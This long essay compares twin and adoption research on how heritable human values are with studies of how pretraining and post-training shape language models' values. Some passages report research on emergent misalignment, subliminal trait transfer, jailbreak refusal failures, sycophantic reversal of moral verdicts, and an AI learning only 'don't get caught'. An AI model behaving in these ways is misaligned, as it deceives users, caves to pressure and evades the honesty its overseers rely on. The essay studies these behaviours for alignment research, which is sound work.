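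The same could be true of religion, if a disposition to awe made people devout only when their parents took them to church. Suppose that genes acting the same way in every home account for 0.20 of the variance in devoutness, the interaction between genes and home for 0.20, the home by itself for 0.10 and everything else for 0.50. Identical twins would correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30, so the formulas would give 0.40 for genes (A) and 0.10 for the shared home (C). Half of the apparent genetic influence would depend on having a churchgoing home.

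Twins raised apart can reveal an interaction between genes and home environment because their homes differ. In the example, identical twins raised apart would correlate at only 0.20. In Minnesota, the heritability of religiousness was no lower among separated twins than among the male twins who grew up together. The separated sample was small, so a moderate interaction is possible, but the data show no sign of a large one.

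Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, raised other objections to Gusev's view. He argued that if much of the apparent heritability depended on the home, it should shrink as people grow older and move away, but it tends to rise. This is quite a strong argument for political attitudes, because the American twins showed no genetic influence while they lived with their parents, so an interaction with the home would have to appear only after they left. Alexander also noted that the studies Gusev cited, of education, IQ and body weight, had found effects of roughly 2 to 8 percentage points.

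### What DNA adds

Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA, without twins. One method estimates how much of the variation in a trait among thousands of unrelated people is associated with measured differences in their genes. Another compares relatives within a family. Because each child inherits a random selection of each parent's genes, differences between homes cannot distort the result.

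These methods usually give lower figures than twin studies, a gap known as missing heritability. Scott Alexander gives schizophrenia as an example on Astral Codex Ten. Twin studies put its heritability at about 80 percent, one DNA method puts it at about 25 percent, and the best DNA score for predicting the disorder captures about 10 percent. In 2025 the gap set off a heated public argument. Turkheimer calculated a median heritability of 0.048 for 17 behavioral traits, counting only direct genetic effects, which exclude influences that work through the family. Cognitive ability was among the highest, at 0.23. He concluded that for people without an identical twin, genomic information contributes fairly little to differences in behavior. Alexander accused him of confusing what DNA scores can predict with how much genes matter, and Turkheimer answered that he had been clear about which quantity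 he meant.

Nobody has settled why the figures differ, and the answer matters for parents. Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30 on some attitude. The twin formulas then give an A of 0.40 and a C of 0.10. Suppose also that a DNA method gives a heritability of 0.20. The table shows what each explanation would imply if it accounted for the whole gap between 0.40 and 0.20.

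| Explanation of the gap | Genes acting alike in every home | Shared home | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA methods miss rare gene variants | 0.40 | 0.10 | none |
| Identical twins have more similar surroundings | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10, surroundings only identical twins share |
| Some genes act only in certain homes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20, genes and home in combination |
| Some genes act only in combination with others | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10, gene combinations |

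E is 0.50 in every row because all four explanations must fit the same correlation between identical twins. A lower heritability would therefore add at most 0.10 to the home's share by itself, or a further 0.20 that depends on the child's genes. Gusev favors a mixture of the second and third explanations. Alexander doubts the interactions that the third involves, and he thinks twin studies are mostly sound. He points out that if genes worked mainly through particular homes, DNA scores should predict better among siblings than among strangers, but they predict worse.

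Twin estimates of heritability also vary between countries. Gusev cites a study of intelligence and lifespan whose twin correlations implied a heritability for IQ of 0.36 in the United States, 0.98 in Sweden and 0.24 in Denmark, with an average of 0.52.

DNA can also provide evidence about parents themselves. Each parent passes on half of their genes and keeps the other half. The half that the child did not inherit can't act inside the child's body, so if it still predicts how the child turns out, it probably does so through what the parents are like and what they do. Comparing the two halves separates the routes:

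effect of inherited genes = direct effect + effect through the parents

effect of non-inherited genes = effect through the parents

In 2018 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that the genes parents don't pass on to their children still predict the children's schooling. Genes that help a mother stay in education may also lead her to read to her children or move near a better school. The method can mislead if people with certain genes live in richer places, or if people choose partners with similar education, because the genes parents pass on then become correlated with the ones they don't. It also captures only the part of parents' influence that the measured genes can predict, which is small.

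Almost all of this DNA research concerns schooling, cognitive ability, health and personality. In Minnesota, the score for education and cognitive performance also predicted social liberalism and authoritarianism, which is the closest this research has come to values. Repeating Kong's comparison with that score would show whether educated parents make their children more liberal other than by passing on their genes. To find out whether devout or conservative parents also pass on their views by means other than genes, researchers would need scores for devoutness and conservatism, and DNA from many parents and their grown children.

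## The argument from child-rearing to AI training

Companies that build AI systems try to give them particular values, such as honesty, and researchers call the problem of doing this successfully alignment. Some people find the example of parents encouraging. In Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths describes parenthood as a kind of proof of concept, since every generation has had to instill values in strange new minds that would one day run society, and society has carried on.

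Scott Alexander gave a more detailed version of this hope in a published conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Alexander argued that when parents punish a child for stealing, the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Sociopaths learn only the second lesson, but most people acquire a real aversion to stealing that grows into a sense of ethics, and a few of them would stay honest even with absolute power. Alexander understood Yudkowsky to believe that AI systems would learn only the second lesson. Yudkowsky replied, in what he called a facile answer, that the Soviets had also believed people have no innate instincts and had tried and failed to make a new kind of human on that theory.

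Both men made claims about how much of a person's values comes from teaching, which twin and adoption studies try to measure. AI researchers had begun to argue about those studies in 2022, though at first they focused on genes rather than parents.

### Shard theory and its critic

Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, proposed shard theory to explain how people come to have values. Filan (2023), who interviewed Pope for a podcast, presented it as relevant to whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly pursue one coherent goal or have a jumble of desires that different situations bring out. Pope and Turner think people have such a jumble. In their view, genes supply fairly simple reward circuits, which strengthen thoughts and actions that lead to something pleasant, such as a sweet taste. More complex values develop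 through experience. For example, a girl who gets cake and attention at her grandmother's house may come to value the visits, then her grandmother, and eventually kindness to old people in general.

They argued that genes cannot directly specify a value such as the fear of death. The idea of death forms in brain cells whose location varies from person to person, and young children do not have the idea at all, so genes have no fixed place to attach the fear. Pope added that the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, too few to specify the brain's connections. Jacob Cannell, who holds a stronger version of this view, estimated that those connections can store about a million times as much information as the genome. Another participant correctly objected that a short program can produce a long output, but that output contains no more independent detail than the program.

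The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this was close to a "blank slate" theory and that twin research contradicted it. Political, religious and moral values are heritable, and the shared home has relatively little influence on many of them. Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few circuits before birth, heritability should fall as people gain experience, but it often rises. He cited a meta-analysis of 476 heritability estimates for animal behavior, which averaged 0.24. He thought the argument about brain cells misunderstood evolution, because genes build hands even though nobody can say how they do that either.

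The objection surprised Pope, because he had assumed that genes explain about half of the variance in values. He and Turner had been describing how genes influence values, and their account rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Reward circuits can differ between people, and they keep operating throughout life, so their influence can grow. Pope compared this to an AI system that learns from rewards, which starts out acting at random and comes to reflect its reward rule only as training goes on.

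Turner's best example was mathematical ability. It is heritable, yet evolution can hardly have built a circuit for algebra, so genes presumably affect it indirectly, perhaps through how quickly certain brain regions learn. Another reader pointed out that playing basketball is probably heritable because height is.

Steven Byrnes, whose picture of the brain Pope and Turner drew on heavily, applied the same reasoning to politics. Suppose Alice's inborn rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarianism, but nobody in her sheltered childhood argues for it. She will not be an authoritarian child. As an adult she will meet more people, read more, and find the arguments appealing when she comes across them. This fits the finding that the American twins' conservatism showed no genetic influence until they had left home, although the German study found no significant increase with age in genetic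 influence on authoritarianism itself.

Miller's evidence therefore does little to undermine shard theory. It would count against the view that children simply adopt the values their parents teach, but neither Pope nor Turner had claimed that. Miller made a stronger point in asking for an evolutionary account of why people have the rewards they do. Shard theory does little to explain this, and Turner agreed, for example, that evolution had shaped people to care more about their own group.

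### What heritability figures license

Kaj Sotala, another participant, asked Miller what readers should infer from the heritability figures, since the most natural reading is wrong. When Sotala had asked elsewhere, the most popular answer was that heritability is useful mainly for breeding animals. Miller replied that high heritability combined with a small lasting effect of the home has practical implications in many areas of life, and recommended a book on the subject.

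Heritability figures give no information about how any one person develops, as Moore and Shenk (2016) stress. A heritability of 0.40 for conservatism supports the limited prediction that if everyone in that population had the same genes and nothing else changed, the standard deviation of their scores would fall to about 0.77 of its current value (the square root of 0.60).

So the figures cannot be applied directly to AI systems. Heritability is undefined without variation, and a company that trains a single model has no population of models with varying "genes". Anyone who wants to use the evidence has to argue from what it shows about parents.

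### How much deliberate parenting does

In the discussion under the post *Framing AI Childhoods*, Turner argued that people succeed in shaping their children's values because they understand how children learn. He gave the example of a boy who scowls while agreeing to clean his room. A parent can tell without a brain scan that the boy will do it for a snack today and probably won't do it later, when nobody is there to reward or punish him.

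His critic thought this understanding explains very little. Most children grow up with values like their parents' because they have their parents' genes and live in a similar environment, through processes that nobody plans, such as copying adults who aren't paying attention to them. The critic did think deliberate effort works, and guessed that if someone paid a group of parents to raise children who love playing the piano, about 35 percent of the children would love it, compared with about 3 percent otherwise.

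The guess may be wrong, but it shows how a strong influence can be almost undetectable in twin data. Going from 3 to 35 percent takes a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations in how much children like the piano. If one family in a hundred made this effort, it would explain only about 3 percent of the variance in who loves the piano, which most twin studies could not distinguish from zero.

Turner conceded that deliberate parenting is probably not the main reason children resemble their parents. He also claimed that someone unscrupulous could give a person a repugnant new moral concern within about a week by secretly stimulating the reward centers of that person's brain, though he acknowledged that nobody has observed this.

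### Parents as characters

In his 2025 essay *Heritability*, Byrnes offers the rule of thumb that what parents do has little or no effect on their children's adult personality, intelligence and mental health. He attaches four caveats, including that the rule covers only fairly common, middle-class ways of raising children, which leaves out poverty, severe neglect and rare skill. His example of rare skill is David Burns, a psychotherapist who claims to relieve many people's depression in a single two-hour session. Byrnes finds it plausible that a child adopted and raised by Burns would be much less prone to depression.

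Byrnes's next caveat is that the home has large effects on some things. Parents set defaults, such as a religious denomination, and make unusual choices possible. An average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living in Churubusco, Indiana, but someone who grew up there is much more likely to live there because they already know what the place is like. Byrnes also points out that a happy childhood is worth having whatever kind of adult the child becomes. His last caveat is that a small effect can still be worth the effort. Skilled parents may not be able to turn the weakest student in a high school class into Einstein, but they may help him hold down a job and stay out of prison.

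The rule holds up better for personality than for values. Byrnes says that people shouldn't claim to be liberal because they grew up in a liberal household. The Minnesota adoptees show that households have some influence on who becomes a liberal, though Byrnes is right that no individual can know how a different childhood would have turned out.

In a later exchange, a reader raised the familiar objection that a low C can hide the effects of what parents do differently with each child. Byrnes answered that a parent who responds well to one child probably responds better than average to the others, which should make siblings alike and raise C. The reader then suggested a weaker claim, that what parents do has little *predictable* effect on their children. This is just as discouraging for anyone hoping to train a machine, because an unpredictable effect can't be used to give a system a chosen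 value.

Byrnes explains the weak influence of parents by arguing that they don't train their children at all, but are characters in the world where the child learns. He illustrates this with a variant of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Suppose its makers instead hired people online to play against it, from beginners to experts. The opponents would affect which moves the program learned, but it would still be learning to win, even if they all wanted it to lose graciously. Similarly, a child's brain rewards the child by rules that evolution set, and the parents are among the people the child learns to deal with.

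In an earlier post, *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes compared a parent's praise with the reward a defiant child gets from defiance itself. The first two columns below follow his comparison, and the third adds a developer who trains a model with rewards. His daily numbers are illustrative guesses.

| | Child's own reward for defiance | Parent's praise | Developer's reward |
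|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The defiant thought itself | Behavior the parent happens to notice | Output the developer's tests can score |
| Does it work as a reward? | Always | Sometimes, and it may put the child off | Yes, because training adjusts the model toward it |
| How often | Perhaps 3,000 times a day | A few times a day | As often as the developer chooses |

On this account, parental influence fades because learning continues. A boy living with his parents settles into the behavior he finds rewarding around them, and as a man he settles into what he finds rewarding around colleagues and friends. Byrnes admits exceptions, such as accents and some childhood phobias, which can last for life. He also thinks parents compete with others for a child's admiration, since children choose for themselves whom to imitate and from an early age prefer somewhat older children. As an example,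 he cites mothers in the United States, most of whom stopped breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-twentieth century, although their ancestors had always done it.

### Testing the inference

The pessimistic argument is that the home has little effect on adult values, that developers are to AI systems as parents are to children, and that developers should therefore expect little control over their systems' values. One forum user compared alignment to a Mormon family's efforts to raise Mormon children, and mentioned the memoir *Educated*, whose author's parents tried very hard to pass on their religion and failed.

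The first step is flawed because it treats a measurement of ordinary homes in one society as a limit on what any upbringing could do. When C is 0.10, a home would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations above average to produce the 1.5-point shift in the piano example, and only about one home in a million is that unusual. A developer training a model isn't confined to this range, and can choose every text the model reads and repeat a lesson a million times, which no parent has ever done. It would also be a mistake to conclude that training must therefore have a large effect, since nobody knows whether the effect of a home keeps growing in proportion far outside the range researchers have studied.

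Much of what a language model learns in pretraining, its first and longest training stage, comes from text written by a very large number of people. That seems more like growing up in a culture than in one family, and twin studies within a single country cannot measure the effect of a culture.

The second step fails more clearly. Parents pass on their genes without choosing them, whereas developers write the rules by which a model learns, including its reward. Byrnes drew this contrast in a comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, and Turner used it to answer his critic. If children's values vary mostly because their reward circuits vary, then developers control what matters most, so high heritability, though discouraging for parents, is if anything encouraging for developers. In the invented conservatism example near the start, where A is 0.40 and C is 0.22, parents who provide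 a home one standard deviation above average shift their child by 0.47 standard deviations. Someone who could also set the genes one standard deviation above average would get a shift of 1.10.

This is only partly encouraging, because being able to set a reward doesn't mean knowing which one to set. Parents get a good result from genes they don't understand because they are copying a design that has already produced people like themselves, but developers have no such design to copy. Byrnes thinks a full description of the inborn human reward system might run to thousands of lines of code. He doesn't know what sort of reward would make a person sympathetic to authoritarianism, and considers it an open research question. He thinks that if developers could read every thought a system had and reward only the right ones, they would eventually get a system with the values they intended. Without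 that ability, they are partly in the same position as parents, who can punish only the thefts they discover.

A commenter on *Nature less than nurture for AIs* made a related point, that a rock raised in a loving family would just sit there. It is hardly clearer what raising a language model in a loving family would mean, because an environment teaches a model nothing until someone specifies how events in it become rewards or errors. Most children, by contrast, start out motivated to play with others. The video maker Robert Miles has discussed raising an AI like a child, and one forum user summed up the lesson as the need to first build a system that would not destroy the world when someone tried to raise it that way.

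Parental influence also fades partly because children keep learning after they leave home. A model stops learning when its developers stop training it, unless it can keep learning from its own experience. To find out how well a model's values survive further training, researchers need to experiment on models. Children also differ from AI systems in having inborn social drives, and nobody can copy a child or edit a child's brain directly, as a developer can edit a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

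### The spread that remains

One part of the twin evidence holds after all of these corrections, because it does not depend on how little influence parents have. Even if parents could choose both the genes and the home, and chose them so that the average child had exactly the values they wanted, individual children would still vary around that target. In the invented example, E is 0.38, so the standard deviation of that variation would be √0.38, or about 0.62 of the population's. Identical twins from the same home would still differ by about 0.70 population standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for two strangers.

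Some of this is noise in the questionnaire rather than a difference in values. If the reliability of the scale is R, the noise accounts for 1 − R of the variance, and the real spread, in standard deviations of people's true values, is

√((E − (1 − R)) / R)

The table gives the result for several levels of reliability, and the share of children who would end up more than one standard deviation above or below the target.

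| Reliability of the scale | Real spread around the target | More than one standard deviation off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 3.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.3% |
| 0.62 | 0 | none |

In the whole population, 32 percent of people are that far from the average. The bottom rows are plausible for political ideology, because lasting individual experience accounted for almost none of the variance in the Virginia family model. But the cloned fish suggest that some real variation remains when genes and surroundings are the same.

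The hope that began with Griffiths is therefore weak support for the idea that developers can reliably control an AI's values. Child-rearing shows that a mind can take on values close to its teachers', but not that teachers can make this happen every time. About two thirds of Americans keep the religion, or lack of one, that they grew up with, and shared genes account for some of that. This would reassure a developer who needed only a good chance of success, but a company that releases a powerful system wants a procedure that rarely fails.

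The size of the spread in the twin data does not carry over to machines. In AI training, E would correspond to whatever differs between two runs with the same design and data, such as the random numbers each model starts from and the order in which it sees examples. A developer can measure how much these differences matter by training the same model several times, which parents cannot do with a child.

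### Accepting that descendants will differ

The same evidence can support the opposite attitude, that differences between generations are not a failure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, the society's president argues that people have always faced the alignment problem, because each generation has had to produce autonomous, intelligent beings who share its values and goals but can also change or even reject them. A truly intelligent system should notice when the world has changed and revise its goals, so greater intelligence may inevitably bring greater autonomy. The president also questions whether anybody really wants robots that suppress their own goals and persuade people that they are doing what people want.

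The forum user who brought up the Mormon family had a similar moral worry. It seems wrong for parents to dictate their children's values, so it may also be wrong to write another sentient being's values and center them on its makers.

People accept a great deal of change in their descendants. Parents whose children leave the church or join the other party rarely conclude that having children was a mistake. But this change has limits that parents seldom have to think about. Children who reject their parents' religion still have human genes and usually keep most of the surrounding culture, so even a child whose values are one standard deviation from what the parents hoped for holds values that many other people hold. The spread in the table covers only part of the ordinary variation among people, and nothing guarantees that an AI system whose training went wrong would fall within that range.

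Accepting a new generation's values is also easier because power passes to it slowly. It takes several decades to replace the old one, and almost none of its members can impose their values on everyone else. Alexander's worry was about a sociopath with absolute power. A society can live with one thief in a hundred households, and it could probably live with an AI system that disagreed with its makers about religion or taxes, if the system had no more power than a person. The case for treating AI systems as descendants is therefore weakest for those that would have the most power.

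## How lasting are the values trained into language models?

Researchers who have a language model's weights could run the twin comparison as an experiment, because they can copy the model and train each copy differently. They would put each of several starting models through the same set of training courses and repeat every combination with different random seeds, which fix chance details such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Copies of one starting model trained differently are like identical twins raised apart, and different starting models trained the same way are like adopted siblings. Differences between seeds would count as E.

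Most such experiments start with a model that has just finished pretraining and vary its post-training, the later stages in which developers steer the model toward chosen behavior. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

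No published study seems to have measured how much of the difference in models' values comes from the starting model, the training data and the random seed. Researchers have come close for two other traits, reasoning errors and refusal of harmful requests.

### Two near-twin studies

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. They fine-tuned two starting models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, with three random seeds per combination. Models that shared a starting model had more similar biases than models that shared instructions, so the researchers concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned.

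The paper's reported distances show that models with the same starting point were about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, while models with the same instructions were about 4 percent closer. The starting point clearly mattered more than the instructions, but the effect was small, and most of the variation was unrelated to either grouping.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, come closest to a literal twin study. They trained 150 small models, using 25 mixtures of pretraining data, three pretraining runs on each mixture, and two post-training seeds for each run. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse about 3,200 harmful requests worded to get past its safeguards. The first column of figures shows how they divided the variance in models' overall failure rates. The second is a rough calculation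 of what makes models fail on different prompts.

| Source of the difference | How often refusals fail | Which prompts get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 14% |
| Pretraining run on the same data | 32% | 78% |
| Order of post-training examples | 19% | 7% |

The second column is calculated from three correlations. Models that shared neither data nor a pretraining run correlated at 0.779 across the prompts, because almost any model fails on certain prompts. Sharing the data raised the correlation to 0.811, and sharing the pretraining run raised it to 0.984. The column gives each increase as a share of 0.221, the gap between 0.779 and perfect agreement.

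Chance therefore matters a great deal in pretraining. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with the same seed on their own hardware, the new models were barely more like the original than models trained with other seeds were. This is comparable to the cloned fish that differed on their first day of life.

Post-training looks unimportant in both columns only because Chang and colleagues varied just the order of its examples. Only studies that vary the content of post-training can test whether it can change a model's values.

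### Values that begin in pretraining

During preference training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the language model's answers, roughly as a parent gives praise. They build reward models from language models too, and in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the underlying language model affects the scores. They studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

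The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The pretrained models showed the same split before any preference training, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different kinds and amounts of preference data. Earlier work by the same group found that the choice of starting model explained about 27 percent of the variance in how reward models' rankings differed. That is the closest equivalent to a heritability estimate for models' values, though it covers only two model families and one-word answers.

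Pretraining text can also shape how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding invented documents about AI behaving badly made the models misbehave more often, and adding documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Changing the pretraining text is closer to changing the culture children grow up in than to changing their home.

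### Values that post-training sets

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined when during post-training models acquire the opinions they express. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and strongly. When a small Llama model trained on real conversations between people and an older chatbot, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of that training. When the same starting model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the neutral share hardly changed and the supportive share rose by 15 points.

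The difference matches the training data. About 72 percent of the relevant conversations in the first set were neutral, while 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Both sets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these models picked up opinions nobody had meant to teach them.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the answers much less than fine-tuning had. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, nearly as much as the largest shift from fine-tuning. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the better and worse answers differ more in style than in values.

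When they wrote pairs of answers that disagreed about values, the outcome depended on the method:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which penalizes a model for departing from its earlier answers, left opinions on immigration almost unchanged.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) strengthened an opinion the model already leaned toward, by 53 points, but moved it only partway toward an opinion it leaned against.

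A weaker penalty allowed larger changes under PPO. How long early values last is therefore partly a setting that developers choose.

Evidence from a much larger system also supports the view that fine-tuning matters most. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, given only supervised fine-tuning, scored much like the released versions on safety tests, even though the released versions had also gone through every later stage of training. Google DeepMind had expected otherwise and warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

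*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) helps reconcile the evidence for pretraining with the evidence for post-training. The researchers tested whether models abandon a moral judgment under pressure. In one story, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, "wrong", themselves and had the user reply that the act was probably acceptable. At 741 points in the training of 30 models, they measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after this reply than after a neutral remark.

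How often a model gave way was usually set before post-training, which typically raised or lowered the rate by about 11 percentage points. Which stories it gave way on was determined mostly during post-training. For Tülu-3 8B, using the version from after preference training removed 85 percent of the remaining error in predicting which stories would sway the finished model. Using a sibling model that developers had trained differently from the same starting model removed only 19 percent. Models that skipped supervised fine-tuning were exceptions and kept more of the starting model's pattern.

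Chang and colleagues found that a model's weak points come from its pretraining run, which seems to contradict this. But their models all had the same post-training, and Huang and Cai's sibling models did not. The share of differences between models attributed to pretraining or post-training depends on how much each varies in the sample, as with homes in twin and adoption studies.

### Replacing one set of values with another

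Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether further training can remove a value learned in earlier training. They used survey questions that most Republicans and most Democrats answer differently, and trained models on eleven mixtures of Republican and Democratic answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. They then trained eleven of the resulting models again on each mixture in turn.

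A second round of supervised fine-tuning erased the first. Whatever a model had learned before, it became balanced when the new examples were split about evenly between the two sides. With direct preference optimization (DPO), models trained on balanced examples stayed near their old opinions, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to return to the middle. With reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own sampled answers, some models did not return to the middle under any mixture of examples.

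Two models can also give the same answers but differ in how easily those answers change. For Llama models that all favored Democratic answers after two stages of training, the table shows the share of those answers that switched to Republican ones under three kinds of pressure.

| Lean after the first stage | Prompt orders the Republican answer | Last training stage partly undone | Further training on Republican answers |
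|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The 59 percent is less surprising than it looks, since undoing the last stage takes a model back toward what it was before. The final column is better evidence that a value can still affect a model after it has been overwritten. Among models that went through three stages, further training switched 83 percent of answers in those that had started out Republican, compared with 28 percent in those that had been Democratic throughout. Testing only the finished models' opinions would not have shown which ones would change back so easily.

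### Lessons that spread

Parents hope that teaching a child not to steal will make the child honest in general. Language models also generalize from narrow lessons, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) builds on that finding. As its title indicates, it is harder to confine the bad behavior to the narrow task than to produce it broadly. In this case, a small amount of later training overrides earlier training and has wide effects.

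A model can pick up a trait from training data that has nothing to do with that trait. This is called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes developed a preference for cats. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in smaller open models. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same starting model. But it can also occur between different model families when the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions.

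Liu and colleagues found that political and religious opinions can transfer this way. They had partisan Llama models answer sets of 5,000 ordinary questions, including pronoun puzzles and school mathematics, then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. In every combination, the smaller models leaned toward the side of the partisan model whose answers they were trained on.

The mechanism is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect, in its title, to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to a model's weights. Liu and colleagues used LoRA in their main experiments. They describe a check with full fine-tuning, but it concerned a different result, so the transfer of opinions might depend on LoRA too.

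If traits are passed on this way, removing bad examples from the training data may not remove the trait. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering supervised fine-tuning examples often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three "hereditary" traits of Gemini models, including negative emotion and confusion about the date, and discusses seven possible reasons for the failure.

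### What a model says and what it does

Most of these experiments measure a model's opinions, which are easier to measure than its conduct. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most of the models differed more from their closest country than any two countries differed from each other, and the more advanced models were very similar to one another.

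Zhang and colleagues also argue that each model has a stable core of values that resists correction. Some of their evidence is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer when asked to choose emoji. This shows that the models make consistent mistakes, but not that they have consistent values. A stable core is also hard to reconcile with how easily Liu and colleagues replaced one set of opinions with another.

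Other researchers have tried to measure more than how models describe their own values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' ratings of their own values with their responses to 1,440 situations in which values conflict. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trains models on survey items about values and then tests them on scenarios that stand in for behavior. Both improve on self-description, but a written answer about a conflict is still more like an answer to the moral dilemmas in twin studies than like the Swedish records of who ran for office.

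Refusals and changes of verdict are closer to conduct, because they are things the model does. But they happen within a few exchanges, while companies increasingly give models tasks that last for hours. None of the experiments on training stages tracked values through tasks that long, so whether trained values last through them is largely unmeasured.

### Whether training shapes AI more than upbringing shapes people

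A model's starting point, unlike a child's genes, is itself the result of training. Christian and colleagues, for example, trace a reward model's preference for freedom back to pretraining, an earlier stage of learning on text that developers had collected. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more, but either answer supports the view that training shapes a model's values.

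The effects are also large. Fine-tuning on Republican or Democratic answers moved copies of one Llama model from almost complete agreement with one party to almost complete agreement with the other. Among the Virginia twins, parents whose combined influence was one standard deviation toward the Republicans shifted a child's party by less than half a standard deviation. Tice and colleagues report a drop in misalignment from 45 to 9 percent, which is about 1.2 standard deviations using the conversion from the piano example. With a C of 0.10, only about one home in 16,000 would shift a child that far. The comparison is loose because the model's standard deviation measures variation among its answers, not among people. Post-training also weakened the effect.

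Models can also exaggerate the opinions in their training examples, whereas children of very conservative parents are usually conservative but less so than their parents. Liu and colleagues found that when most of the examples favored one party, the model favored it by an even larger margin on the questions the training covered. On other questions, the shift was smaller and leveled off once about 70 percent of the examples came from one side. Training models to reason before answering brought their opinions roughly back into proportion with the examples.

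Developers can also write down the character they want in more detail than any parent could enforce. In *Open Character Training* (2025), researchers wrote constitutions for 11 personas and trained three released models on each, first with pairs of better and worse answers and then with text in which the model reflects on its own character. The method shows what developers can attempt, but how long the character lasts is a separate question.

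Scott Viteri made a broader version of the argument in *Nature less than nurture for AIs*. He wrote that the most capable AI systems already share nearly the same design, so their training data and procedure should matter more than their architecture. He also expects minds that work well to arrive at similar concepts, and therefore similar values, since values are made of concepts. He argued that even octopuses would have to learn to cooperate across the whole planet before they could invent language models, and by then they would have reasonably human values. Zhang and colleagues' survey answers are mild evidence against this convergence, since most models' stated values fell outside the range found across human countries even though the models had learned from human text.

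Steven Byrnes replied to Viteri with the example of a chess program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. Even in a loving family, it would learn only chess, because its makers gave it no other motive. Viteri answered that programmers can supply motives with light intervention, by shaping how a system interacts with its surroundings. Their disagreement is partly about terms. Byrnes counts the choice of what a system learns from as nature, and Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, but developers make that choice whichever label is used.

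Training can influence a model's values strongly without controlling them precisely. The fine-tuned models picked up opinions from data meant to teach them to follow instructions, leaned further than the balance of their examples, and passed their leanings on through arithmetic. Developers can train several versions and keep the best, but repeating only post-training with a new seed changes little. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 between their "identical twin" models. Repeating pretraining means repeating the longest stage.
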